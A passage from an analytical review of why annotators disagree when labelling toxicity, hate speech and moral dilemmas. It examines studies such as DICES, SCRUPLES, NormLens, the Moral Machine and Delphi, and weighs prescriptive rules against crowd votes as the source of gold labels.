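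Suvarna and colleagues also asked a different question: whether a post would be toxic *to the group it was about*. Outsiders had to predict how other people would react, and they may sometimes have predicted wrongly. The resulting disagreement would come from unequal knowledge rather than different standards.

### Over a hundred annotators per conversation

A far larger panel makes it easier to distinguish differences between groups from chance. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from different age and ethnic groups. They later removed 19 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

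Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If an annotator answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted that annotator's overall label as "unsafe". About a third of the overall labels were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

Under this rule, an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Some of the disagreement in DICES may therefore come from how the researchers combined the answers.

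In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts also write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know.

Researchers disagree about how much demographic groups matter in this data. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed 1,340 conversations, as many as the two parts of DICES combined, and found that combinations of race, gender and age play a major role. *GRASP* (2023), which measures agreement within and between groups, also found systematic disagreement between groups defined by such combinations in two datasets.

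By contrast, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) calls the demographic signal in the 350 conversations weak. The largest coefficient for predicting ratings from demographics was 0.56, for race, compared with 2.06, for age, in Kumar and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because the two datasets use different rating scales, and because a large coefficient for one group doesn't show how much of the variation all the groups explain.

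The number of annotators also limits conclusions about combinations of traits. Five ethnic categories, two genders and three age groups make 30 combinations, so the 104 annotators average three or four per combination. Having them rate more conversations would give a better picture of those few people, but not of the group they represent.

### Eight regions of the world

The surveys described so far cover only the United States, except for the larger part of DICES, which also includes annotators from India. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments, and the results give these ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

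Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The widest gap, 0.39 points, is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between Black and white annotators in Sap and colleagues' study.

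Half of the annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the regional differences were only slightly smaller among them. This suggests that unclear instructions were not the main cause, although defining the top of the scale does little to clarify the rest. Language may explain some of the differences. All the annotators reported a high level of English, but people can read a language well and still misjudge how rude a phrase sounds to native speakers.

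Differences between individuals within a country explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Some of the 39.5% may not reflect different standards, because some people may give higher ratings on any scale.

To look for the source of these differences, Davani and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire on six moral values. Two helped explain the regional gaps: Care, which concerns avoiding harm to others, and Purity, which concerns avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale of 1 to 5, gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and the same difference on Purity raised ratings by 0.05 points. These effects are small, so most of the variation between individuals must come from something else.

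Davani and colleagues conclude that individuals' moral values matter more than those of their countries, but their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. A country's average Care score had a larger coefficient (0.27) than an individual's departure from that average (0.14). The country coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), but with only 21 countries, the estimate was bound to be imprecise.

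### Clear group differences, poor predictions

A difference between groups can be almost certainly real and still barely help predict how one person will label a comment. Suppose 1,000 LGBTQ+ people and 1,000 other people label the same comment, and 410 of the LGBTQ+ people and 300 of the others call it toxic. The odds ratio is close to the 1.64 given earlier. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one in a million surveys.

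Knowing which group a person belongs to doesn't help us guess their label, because most people in both groups said "clean". "Clean" is therefore the best guess for everyone, and it is right for 1,290 of the 2,000 people, or 64.5%. Group membership explains about 1.3% of the variance in the labels. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ people can fail to bring any improvement for the same reason.

Knowing an annotator's group changes the best guess about their vote only if the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. With the same odds ratio, 45% of one group and 57% of the other might call a comment toxic. A large panel from the first group would then usually give it the gold label "clean", and a large panel from the second would usually choose "toxic". The make-up of a panel can therefore decide the label of a close item, even though group membership only weakly predicts how any one member will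 vote.

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's view from their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group averages help predict individual labels. They trained a model to predict the labels given by each of 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators. One version of the model also grouped annotators by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and another assigned them at random to groups of the same sizes.

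The real groups worked no better than the random ones. On a 100-point measure that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, the model scored 62.3 for women with the real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men it scored 67.7 and 67.6. The result shows that group membership adds little when the model has already learned from other labels by the same person, but it could still help the model predict the labels of someone whose labels it has not seen.

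Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. They combined five datasets, including DICES, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an annotator ID.

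For annotators the model had seen in training, their ID numbers improved its predictions a lot and their demographics improved them a little. Most of the benefit from demographics came from annotators with a combination of traits that nobody else shared, so the model was using the combination to identify individuals. For new annotators, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions.

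This is fairly strong evidence that these four traits are poor predictors of individual labels, at least among Americans. Information about a stranger could still help predict their labels, because Orlikowski and colleagues had no data on beliefs, which were the best predictors in Sap and colleagues' study, and because a model can miss a weak signal. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that in 2023 Eve Fleisig and colleagues found demographics more useful than ID numbers. Xu and colleagues report good results on Kumar and colleagues' data for a model that uses demographics, but 40% of the annotators in that test were also in the training data.

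### Which patterns should count

The surveys show that disagreement about toxicity is partly systematic. They can't show that every pattern reflects an equally valid point of view, because prejudices can also be stable and widely shared. The people who gave low toxicity ratings to anti-Black posts were not answering at random, but that is no reason to think they were right.

Researchers treat such patterns differently. Sap and colleagues call the low ratings a bias. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately speak of diversity instead, and reject the assumption that differences between groups should be removed. Suvarna and colleagues recommend using the targeted group's labels as the gold standard.

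Each of these choices depends on a judgment that can't be made from the labels alone. Calling a low rating biased requires independent grounds for thinking the post is racist, such as an argument about what it implies. The case for preferring insiders is stronger if toxicity means harm to the people a post is about, since they are likely to know more about that harm, than if it means breaking a rule that applies to everyone. Insiders also disagree with one another, and Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a single score for a group hides the range of views within it.

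## Experiments that change the instructions

Surveys of annotators don't rule out a simpler explanation, that people may disagree about toxicity because nobody has told them exactly what counts as toxic. If so, clearer instructions should reduce the disagreement. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. Several research groups have tried to reduce disagreement, usually by changing one thing about the task while keeping the comments the same.

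### A personal opinion or a written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive instructions, under which annotators give their own opinions, and prescriptive ones, under which they apply a written rule. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators choose neither approach and instead give annotators a loose definition and take a vote. The resulting labels don't represent the range of opinion or any stated rule.

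The choice of instructions also affects what a split vote means. Under prescriptive instructions, either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and researchers can look for the fault and correct it. Under descriptive instructions, the split may be what the researchers wanted to record.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the second group but saw only a short definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

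| Instructions | Two people agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Disagreement was about three quarters lower with the detailed guidelines. In a group of 20 people, roughly one would dissent on each tweet with the guidelines, and three to five would without them.

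The control group had a short definition to apply, but its members agreed no more than the people who gave their opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same tweets. The definition was evidently not enough to replace people's own standards. However, the researchers told only the group with detailed guidelines to judge objectively and disregard personal feelings, which may have contributed to that group's high agreement.

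Röttger and colleagues took their tweets from an older dataset, choosing only those on which the three original annotators had split two to one. Annotators would presumably disagree less about ordinary tweets, so the guidelines would have less disagreement to remove. The paper also compares agreement within each group, but not how often the groups' majority labels matched. The guidelines could have increased agreement on the label most people already favored, or they could have led annotators to a different one.

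### Short definitions

A short definition had already failed to improve agreement in an earlier experiment. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. They asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 participants, while the other 31 saw no definition. The definition prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on the basis of characteristics such as race or religion.

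Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

The definition also had little visible effect on which tweets people considered hate speech. Ross and colleagues compared the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895. With alpha this low, two groups of this size that answered the same question should have a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.92. The averages are stable despite the disagreement because individual differences largely cancel out across 25 or 31 people.

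People who saw the definition did want to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% compared with 17.6% among the others. They also gave the same answer to the hate-speech question and the banning question 96% of the time. Ross and colleagues think these participants changed their own opinions to match the definition. But the definition was part of Twitter's rules, so participants may instead have reasoned that Twitter should ban whatever its rules prohibit.

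A short definition can still leave a lot of disagreement. Ross and colleagues mention the statement that "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises and may be unfair. Someone unsure whether this is hate speech will probably be just as unsure whether it is a direct attack on people because of their ethnicity.

More elaborate instructions don't always work either. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) wrote new guidelines and used them to relabel 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets. They gave each text a strict label based on whether certain words appear, a relaxed label that allows for harmless uses, and a label for how the text would sound coming from a member of the group it mentions. They expected that spelling out the context would increase agreement, but it did not reliably do so. The result is exploratory, since there were only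 three to five annotators, all of them authors of the paper, but it suggests that the length of the guidelines matters less than whether they make clear how to label the disputed cases.

### Telling annotators more about the comment

Some disagreement may come from what annotators don't know about a comment rather than from how the question is worded. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested this with tweets in African American English, which both annotators and classifiers often misread as toxic. Jigsaw's Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. A classifier that the researchers trained on a widely used dataset labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

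The researchers then collected new labels for 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the tweet. Another group also saw the dialect a computer model had detected and a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

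| | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect shown | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected ignorance of the dialect rather than different standards. However, Sap and colleagues point out that people may also have avoided calling a tweet offensive so as not to seem prejudiced.

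The average label moved in the experiment, but it is unclear whether annotators agreed more, because the paper reports agreement only for all conditions combined. Two annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone (kappa = 0.48) and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally (kappa = 0.30). Even when annotators had considered the author's race, 41% of their answers on whether a tweet could offend anyone were "no", 28% were "maybe" and 30% were "yes".

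Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured separately how unsure each annotator was and how much annotators disagreed. They had annotators rate the toxicity of 50 short comments from Wikipedia discussion pages by marking a range of acceptable ratings on a scale. A wide range means the annotator is unsure. Ranges that barely overlap mean annotators disagree, even if each is sure.

Showing annotators each comment's parent (the comment it replied to) narrowed the ranges by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Across all 50 comments, annotators became more certain but did not agree more. Disagreement rose by 3.5%, though this could be chance. After seeing the parent, one annotator may become more certain that a comment is rude, and another that it is fair. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that longer context did not increase agreement on entailment.

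### Experts in place of the crowd

Expert annotators know more, but they may also share a rule that isn't in the instructions. In 2016 Zeerak Talat compared crowd workers with experts in labelling hate speech on Twitter. According to Zhang and colleagues, the amateurs were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and models trained on the experts' labels performed better. Zhang and colleagues treat the amateurs' extra labels as mistakes. But the experts were feminist activists, as Röttger and colleagues note, so they probably shared a view of what counts as hate speech as well as knowledge of the subject. The models' better performance doesn't show that the experts were right, since consistent labels are easier to learn whatever standard they follow.

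The safety experts in Aroyo and colleagues' study judged chatbot conversations much more strictly than the crowd did, so experts are not always more lenient. The direction of the difference seems to depend on which rules the experts have in mind.

Expertise may not produce much agreement without a shared rule. Before their survey, Ross and colleagues labelled 541 tweets themselves, with two of the six researchers judging each one. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, and their alpha was 0.38. This was higher than the alpha for either group of lay participants, who labelled only 20 tweets, but far below Krippendorff's minimum.

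Small teams can develop a shared rule through training and meetings. Wang and colleagues found 24 datasets whose creators held such meetings to check quality, and ten whose creators mention revising the guidelines afterwards. When such a team agrees closely, its members may have become better at recognising hate speech, or they may have learned one another's habits.

### Letting annotators discuss

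Discussion can reveal that an annotator misread a text, which a vote would not show. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 people to label texts and then discuss the ones they disagreed about. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a particular place. Neither task involved toxicity. The place task came with an official definition, and 25 of its 40 sentences had known answers.

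The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter each. After two rounds of written discussion, everyone privately chose a final label or declared the case "irresolvable". Two smaller control groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, and one of them saw how the others had voted.

People labeled the sentences with known answers more accurately after discussing them. Looking at the sentences again or seeing the vote made no detectable difference, although these control groups had only 24 and 26 people. Dissenters did not simply give in, since groups that started two against one adopted the majority's label only about half the time. Otherwise, they adopted the dissenter's label or failed to agree.

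Discussion did not settle every dispute. If everyone in a group described the case as a matter of personal taste, the odds that the group would agree were about a ninth of the odds in a group where nobody did. If everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds were a little under a quarter of those in a group where nobody did. Participants mentioned fuzzy definitions more often for sarcasm (43%) than for places (28%), and some said that the official definition had settled their dispute about a place. However, participants gave these explanations after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

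Schaekermann and colleagues also promised a bonus for each case on which all members of a group chose the correct answer, so members could earn money by agreeing even when they were not sincere. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree than groups in which some members wrote much more than others, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right.

Chen and Zhang tested whether a discussion can help annotators who took no part in it. Groups discussed the toxicity of the Wikipedia comments and wrote guidelines, and the researchers gave five of these guidelines to new annotators. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the five comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about most, but did not change significantly across all 50. Because the researchers picked those five comments for their high disagreement, some drop would be likely with any new annotators.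 However, another new group, which saw the context instead of the guidelines, showed no significant drop.

The wording of the guidelines may explain why they had so little effect. One guideline, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", settles only a narrow class of comments. Under another, condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but annotators can still disagree about which statements are condescending.

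### Recognising a feature and finding a violation

Even when there is a written rule, annotators' answers depend on how the researcher asks the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code.

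Twenty people looked at each item and said which of the three features it had, without seeing the code. If someone found at least one prohibited feature, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another 20 people read the code and said whether the item violated it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

People were usually less willing to say that an item broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. For the average item, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the two methods by about 10 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The methods gave significantly different results on 37.8% of all meals and 63.3% of the contentious ones. The effect was much weaker for forum comments, the setting closest to toxicity, where results differed significantly on only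 3.5% of all items.

People who knew about the dress code also knew what the judgment was for, and "high skin exposure" may mean something different in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group the setting, such as an office or school, but asked them only about features. This group's answers still differed from direct judgments of whether the clothes violated the code.

Carelessness could also create a gap, because an annotator who answers three questions has more chances to say "yes" by mistake than one who answers a single question. The 16 questions in DICES also gave annotators more chances to make this mistake. But such mistakes matter most for items that clearly break no rule, and the differences were generally more common on contentious items. The researchers themselves suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.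 Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a bad description, but finding that it breaks the building's rules could harm its owner.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the feature labels and another on the direct judgments, then tested both against direct judgments on new items. In all four settings, models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For forum comments, replacing feature labels with direct judgments improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, though results varied a good deal between training runs.

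By this standard, Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive question is still about features, because annotators judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's policy. The guidelines produced high agreement, but a company that used the labels to remove posts might remove more posts than the same annotators would if they made the removal decisions.

### Agreement by decision

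These experiments give some support to the idea that vague questions cause disagreement, since most of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' study disappeared under detailed guidelines. But a detailed rule can change the question people are answering, unlike information about a tweet's dialect or context, which helps them answer the question they already had. The agreement under detailed guidelines therefore doesn't establish which tweets were really hateful.

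If a rule counted a post as hateful whenever it contained a word from a fixed list, annotators would agree almost perfectly. They would agree just as well using a different list that reversed half the verdicts, so their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but not that either list is right about hatefulness. Arhin and colleagues' strict label is close to such a rule. The same people assigned the strict label and a relaxed label to the same texts, and the strict label differed far more from the datasets' original labels.

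High agreement under a rule doesn't show that there was no correct answer beforehand, either. A rule for reading X-rays might help doctors agree, and later surgery could show whether they were right. No comparable test exists for a rule about hate speech. The people who write it have to defend it with reasons, such as the harm that certain posts do, and people who disagree with those reasons can reject the rule and still apply it perfectly.

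Moderators can reply that they need to decide whether to remove a post and to treat similar posts alike, and that neither requires discovering a truth about hatefulness. There is no answer to whether someone driving at 55 is speeding until a legislature sets a speed limit. Similarly, "Does this post break our current policy?" can have a correct answer even if "Is this post hateful?" does not. That answer can change when the policy does. Meta and X have both changed their rules on transphobic hate speech, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the correct label for an unedited old post may now be different.

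This is a good defence of prescriptive labels, as long as developers present them as applications of a particular rule. Röttger and colleagues add that people can read and challenge a written rule, but not the unstated standards of a crowd. No rule decides every case, though. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

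Consistency is also only one test of a rule, since a policy that treated common words of African American English as abuse could be consistent and still unfair to the people who use them. To find out whether a policy is applied consistently, a company has to ask annotators whether posts violate it. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that asking instead whether the posts contain insults or obscenities would give a different answer.

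## Verdicts on moral questions: community votes, surveys and crowd labels

Researchers who want labels for moral questions have mostly counted people's verdicts, because no written policy settles, for example, whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding. Toxicity labels are different in this respect, since a moderator can check a post against the company's policy.

### A forum that votes on who was wrong

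On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts: the poster was wrong, the other person was, everybody was, nobody was, or there is too little information to tell. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, gathered 32,766 of these stories from six months of posts, with 626,714 verdicts. The median story has eight verdicts.

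All seven voters sided with an author who had shut the door on an insurance salesperson. But when an author had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife, seven voters blamed the author and eight did not. Voting mistakes are unlikely to explain such an even split.

Lourie and colleagues say that many situations are divisive, but they don't say how many, and they use the word loosely. They call one story divisive although 61% of its 62 voters gave the same verdict, and another clean-cut although only five of its nine voters did.

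The nearest thing to an overall figure is their estimate for a perfect forecaster, who knows what share of the whole community would give each verdict on a story and always predicts the most popular one. This forecaster would have an F1 score of about 0.71 at predicting which verdict won the actual vote. False alarms and missed cases both lower F1, which reaches 1 only if every prediction is right.

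Close votes and votes with few voters both lower this score, since eight voters, like a small panel of annotators, can easily miss a narrow majority. The score also weights all five verdicts equally, including rare ones like "everybody was wrong", so 0.71 probably makes the typical story look more contested than it is.

The votes have other weaknesses. Voters hear only the author's side. They can read earlier comments before they answer, and those who follow the majority make the vote look more one-sided than independent judgments would. A program made some errors when it extracted the verdicts from the comments, so a lone dissenting verdict may come from a comment that the program misclassified.

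### Divided voters and uncertain models

An ordinary classifier can report the same 50% probability that a voter will blame the author in two different situations. The model may have strong evidence that the community is evenly split, or it may have no evidence of what the community thinks about a story on which everybody in fact agrees.

Lourie and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's last layer. It produces a positive number α for each verdict, and the predicted share of verdict j is

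shareⱼ = αⱼ / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The sizes of the numbers carry the extra information. With only two verdicts, each of these outputs predicts a 50% share:

| α for "author" | α for "other person" | Likely split in the community |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Lopsided, but in an unknown direction |
| 1 | 1 | Any split, all equally likely |
| 50 | 50 | Between 40/60 and 60/40, with about 95% probability |

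The researchers trained this layer on the full count of votes for each story. It predicted the actual vote shares more accurately than a model trained only on the winning verdicts, but an ordinary model trained on the shares did equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from using all the votes rather than from the layer. These scores measure only the accuracy of the predicted shares, not whether the model is uncertain where it should be.

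### Keeping contested cases or leaving them out

ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, by contrast leaves out contested cases. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the scenarios in ETHICS as "clear cut". Each scenario belongs to one of five approaches to ethics, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

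On clear cases, it is reasonable to give each item one label and count any other answer as a mistake. But a high score on those cases is little evidence of how a model handles cases that divide people. SCRUPLES includes divisive cases, so scoring a model against a single verdict becomes partly arbitrary. One more vote against the author who kept quiet about the affair would have produced a tie, and two more would have reversed the gold label.

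In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) put the situations annotators agreed on and those they disagreed on in separate parts of their dataset, NormLens. Each of its roughly 2,200 situations pairs an action with a photograph of a setting, and five annotators said whether the action was wrong, okay or impossible there. For instance, they disagreed about reading a book at a concert. One found it rude, while others found it acceptable or impractical.

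Annotators all agreed on 934 situations, split between two answers on 1,049 and gave all three on 230. Han and colleagues say annotators diverged on about half of the situations, but the counts come to 58%. Much of this disagreement isn't moral. In 727 of the 1,049 situations with two answers, everyone who gave a moral verdict gave the same one, and the others thought the action was impossible. In only 552 situations, a quarter of the total, did at least one annotator say "wrong" and another say "okay".

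A situation counts as split if even one annotator dissents. If these annotators made mistakes as often as those in ChaosNLI, on about one label in twelve, nearly a third of the situations would appear split by accident. However, Han and colleagues had another worker read each annotator's explanation, and they dropped the label if that worker disagreed with it. They kept about 90% of the labels. This check should have removed many mistakes, but it may also have removed defensible minority views.

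### Whom a car should spare

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied moral choices on a much larger scale with the Moral Machine, an online survey whose results they published in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups and chose which group it should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Across the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a cluster that included much of Latin America, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

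A survey of this size measures averages very precisely, but the averages depend on the answers it allows. Visitors had to pick a group even if they thought the difference between the groups shouldn't matter, so someone who saw no reason to prefer a man to a woman still added a vote for one of them. A slight leaning also counted as much as a firm conviction. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people a third option, to treat both groups equally, and most people chose it when the groups were, for example, men and women.

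The way a dilemma is presented can also affect people's choices. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they read a moral dilemma than when they acted it out in virtual reality. They also object that the Moral Machine assumes a future in which cars make such decisions, even though engineers could work on preventing harm directly.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action, and Delphi gave a moral verdict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes these verdicts: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

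The researchers had trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers, most of them educated white Americans. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry 101 and 21,000 from ETHICS. Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of the judgments it had not seen in training. GPT-4 matched it on 79.5%, but it had not been trained on the Norm Bank, so the comparison favours Delphi.

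Visitors soon found answers that were hard to defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. People also got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The site added a disclaimer within days, and later made visitors accept conditions before asking anything.

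Better training might have fixed many of these answers, but Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raise an objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that would apply even to a model that predicted the crowd perfectly. They argue that a majority of crowd workers has no authority to settle a moral question. As they describe the project, three crowd workers judged whether a moral judgment written by the model was plausible, and the majority's answer became the gold label.

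Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. Averaging worked because the guesses scattered around a weight that a scale could confirm. Talat and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat morality the same way, because no measurement can confirm a moral answer. They add that majorities have been badly wrong, noting that many Americans once defended slavery and that in some parts of Europe most people still hold prejudices against Roma. A model trained on the judgments of those majorities could repeat their views as verdicts.

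These two arguments are in some tension but compatible. In the first, nothing can verify a moral answer. The second depends on the possibility that a majority is mistaken, which suggests a standard independent of the vote. Both can hold because a question may have an answer that nothing can verify. Whether moral questions have answers is a matter for philosophy, but the vote alone doesn't supply them either way.

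Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports what people think is right rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is itself a moral verdict, whatever the developers intended. I find this persuasive about Delphi's output, but the objection doesn't apply to every model that learns from moral judgments. An output such as "about 60% of this community would blame the author" is a forecast that further votes could test. The models that Lourie and colleagues trained on SCRUPLES produce forecasts of this kind.

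A more varied group of annotators gives a better description of what people think. It will also produce more conflicting judgments, and a model that returns only one verdict will contradict some of them.

Talat and colleagues have two further complaints:

- Some of the judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a point about health. Annotators who disagree about such an item may be answering different questions.
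- Nobody is accountable for the verdicts. A person who makes a moral judgment can be asked to defend it. The crowd workers had no say in how Delphi used their judgments, and the model can't take responsibility for anything. Talat and colleagues think that moral views develop through debate, which a machine's verdict leaves no room for.

### The defence of learning from cases

Jiang and colleagues say they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. They trace the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for general principles in people's judgments about particular cases.

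They give two reasons for starting from cases rather than rules. The first is that rules can conflict, and AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules when they do. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying, but telling the truth may break a rule against hurting people. The second is that a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

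Jiang and colleagues also concede that a model trained this way picks up the prejudices its annotators share, and that Delphi has limited awareness of other cultures. Rawls later argued that moral theory has to "work from both ends", sometimes revising people's judgments to fit principles and sometimes the reverse. Jiang and colleagues accept this and propose hybrid systems, in which explicit rules constrain a model like Delphi.

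This is a reasonable direction for the research, but it gives up much of what Talat and colleagues disputed. If a principle can overrule the crowd, the crowd's label isn't correct just because the crowd chose it. Somebody also has to choose the principles, which brings back the value judgments the researchers hoped to minimize. Rawls's 1951 procedure relied on the considered judgments of people he regarded as competent, and a crowd worker's quick label may not meet that standard.

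### The same dilemmas, two different questions

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence about where moral disagreement comes from, although it was designed to test whether models treat people differently according to race and gender. The study used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with a choice between two actions. Three annotators labeled which action would benefit a particular person in the story and also said which one they would choose.

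In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. The colleague benefits if the teacher stays silent, but most annotators chose to report the bullying.

| Question | Two annotators agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which action benefits the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| What should be done? (before reading the consequences) | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| What should be done? (after reading them) | 66–69% | 0.36 |

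With two options and three annotators, every vote is either unanimous or two to one. The percentages imply that the annotators agreed unanimously about who benefits on about 94 dilemmas, but agreed unanimously about what to do on only about half of the dilemmas. Where the vote was split, the gold label would have been reversed if one annotator in the majority had voted the other way.

Carelessness alone can't explain this contrast. If both questions had one right answer per dilemma and annotators missed it only through random slips, the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for flip rates would give a slip rate of about 2% for the first question and 22% for the second. The same three people would have had to be about ten times as careless on the second question as on the first, though they answered both in the same spreadsheet. A general failure to understand the stories can't be the cause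 either, because the annotators could hardly have agreed so well on who benefits if they had misunderstood them.

Missing information about the outcomes doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. When the annotators answered the second question again after reading a bad consequence of each action, they agreed only slightly more.

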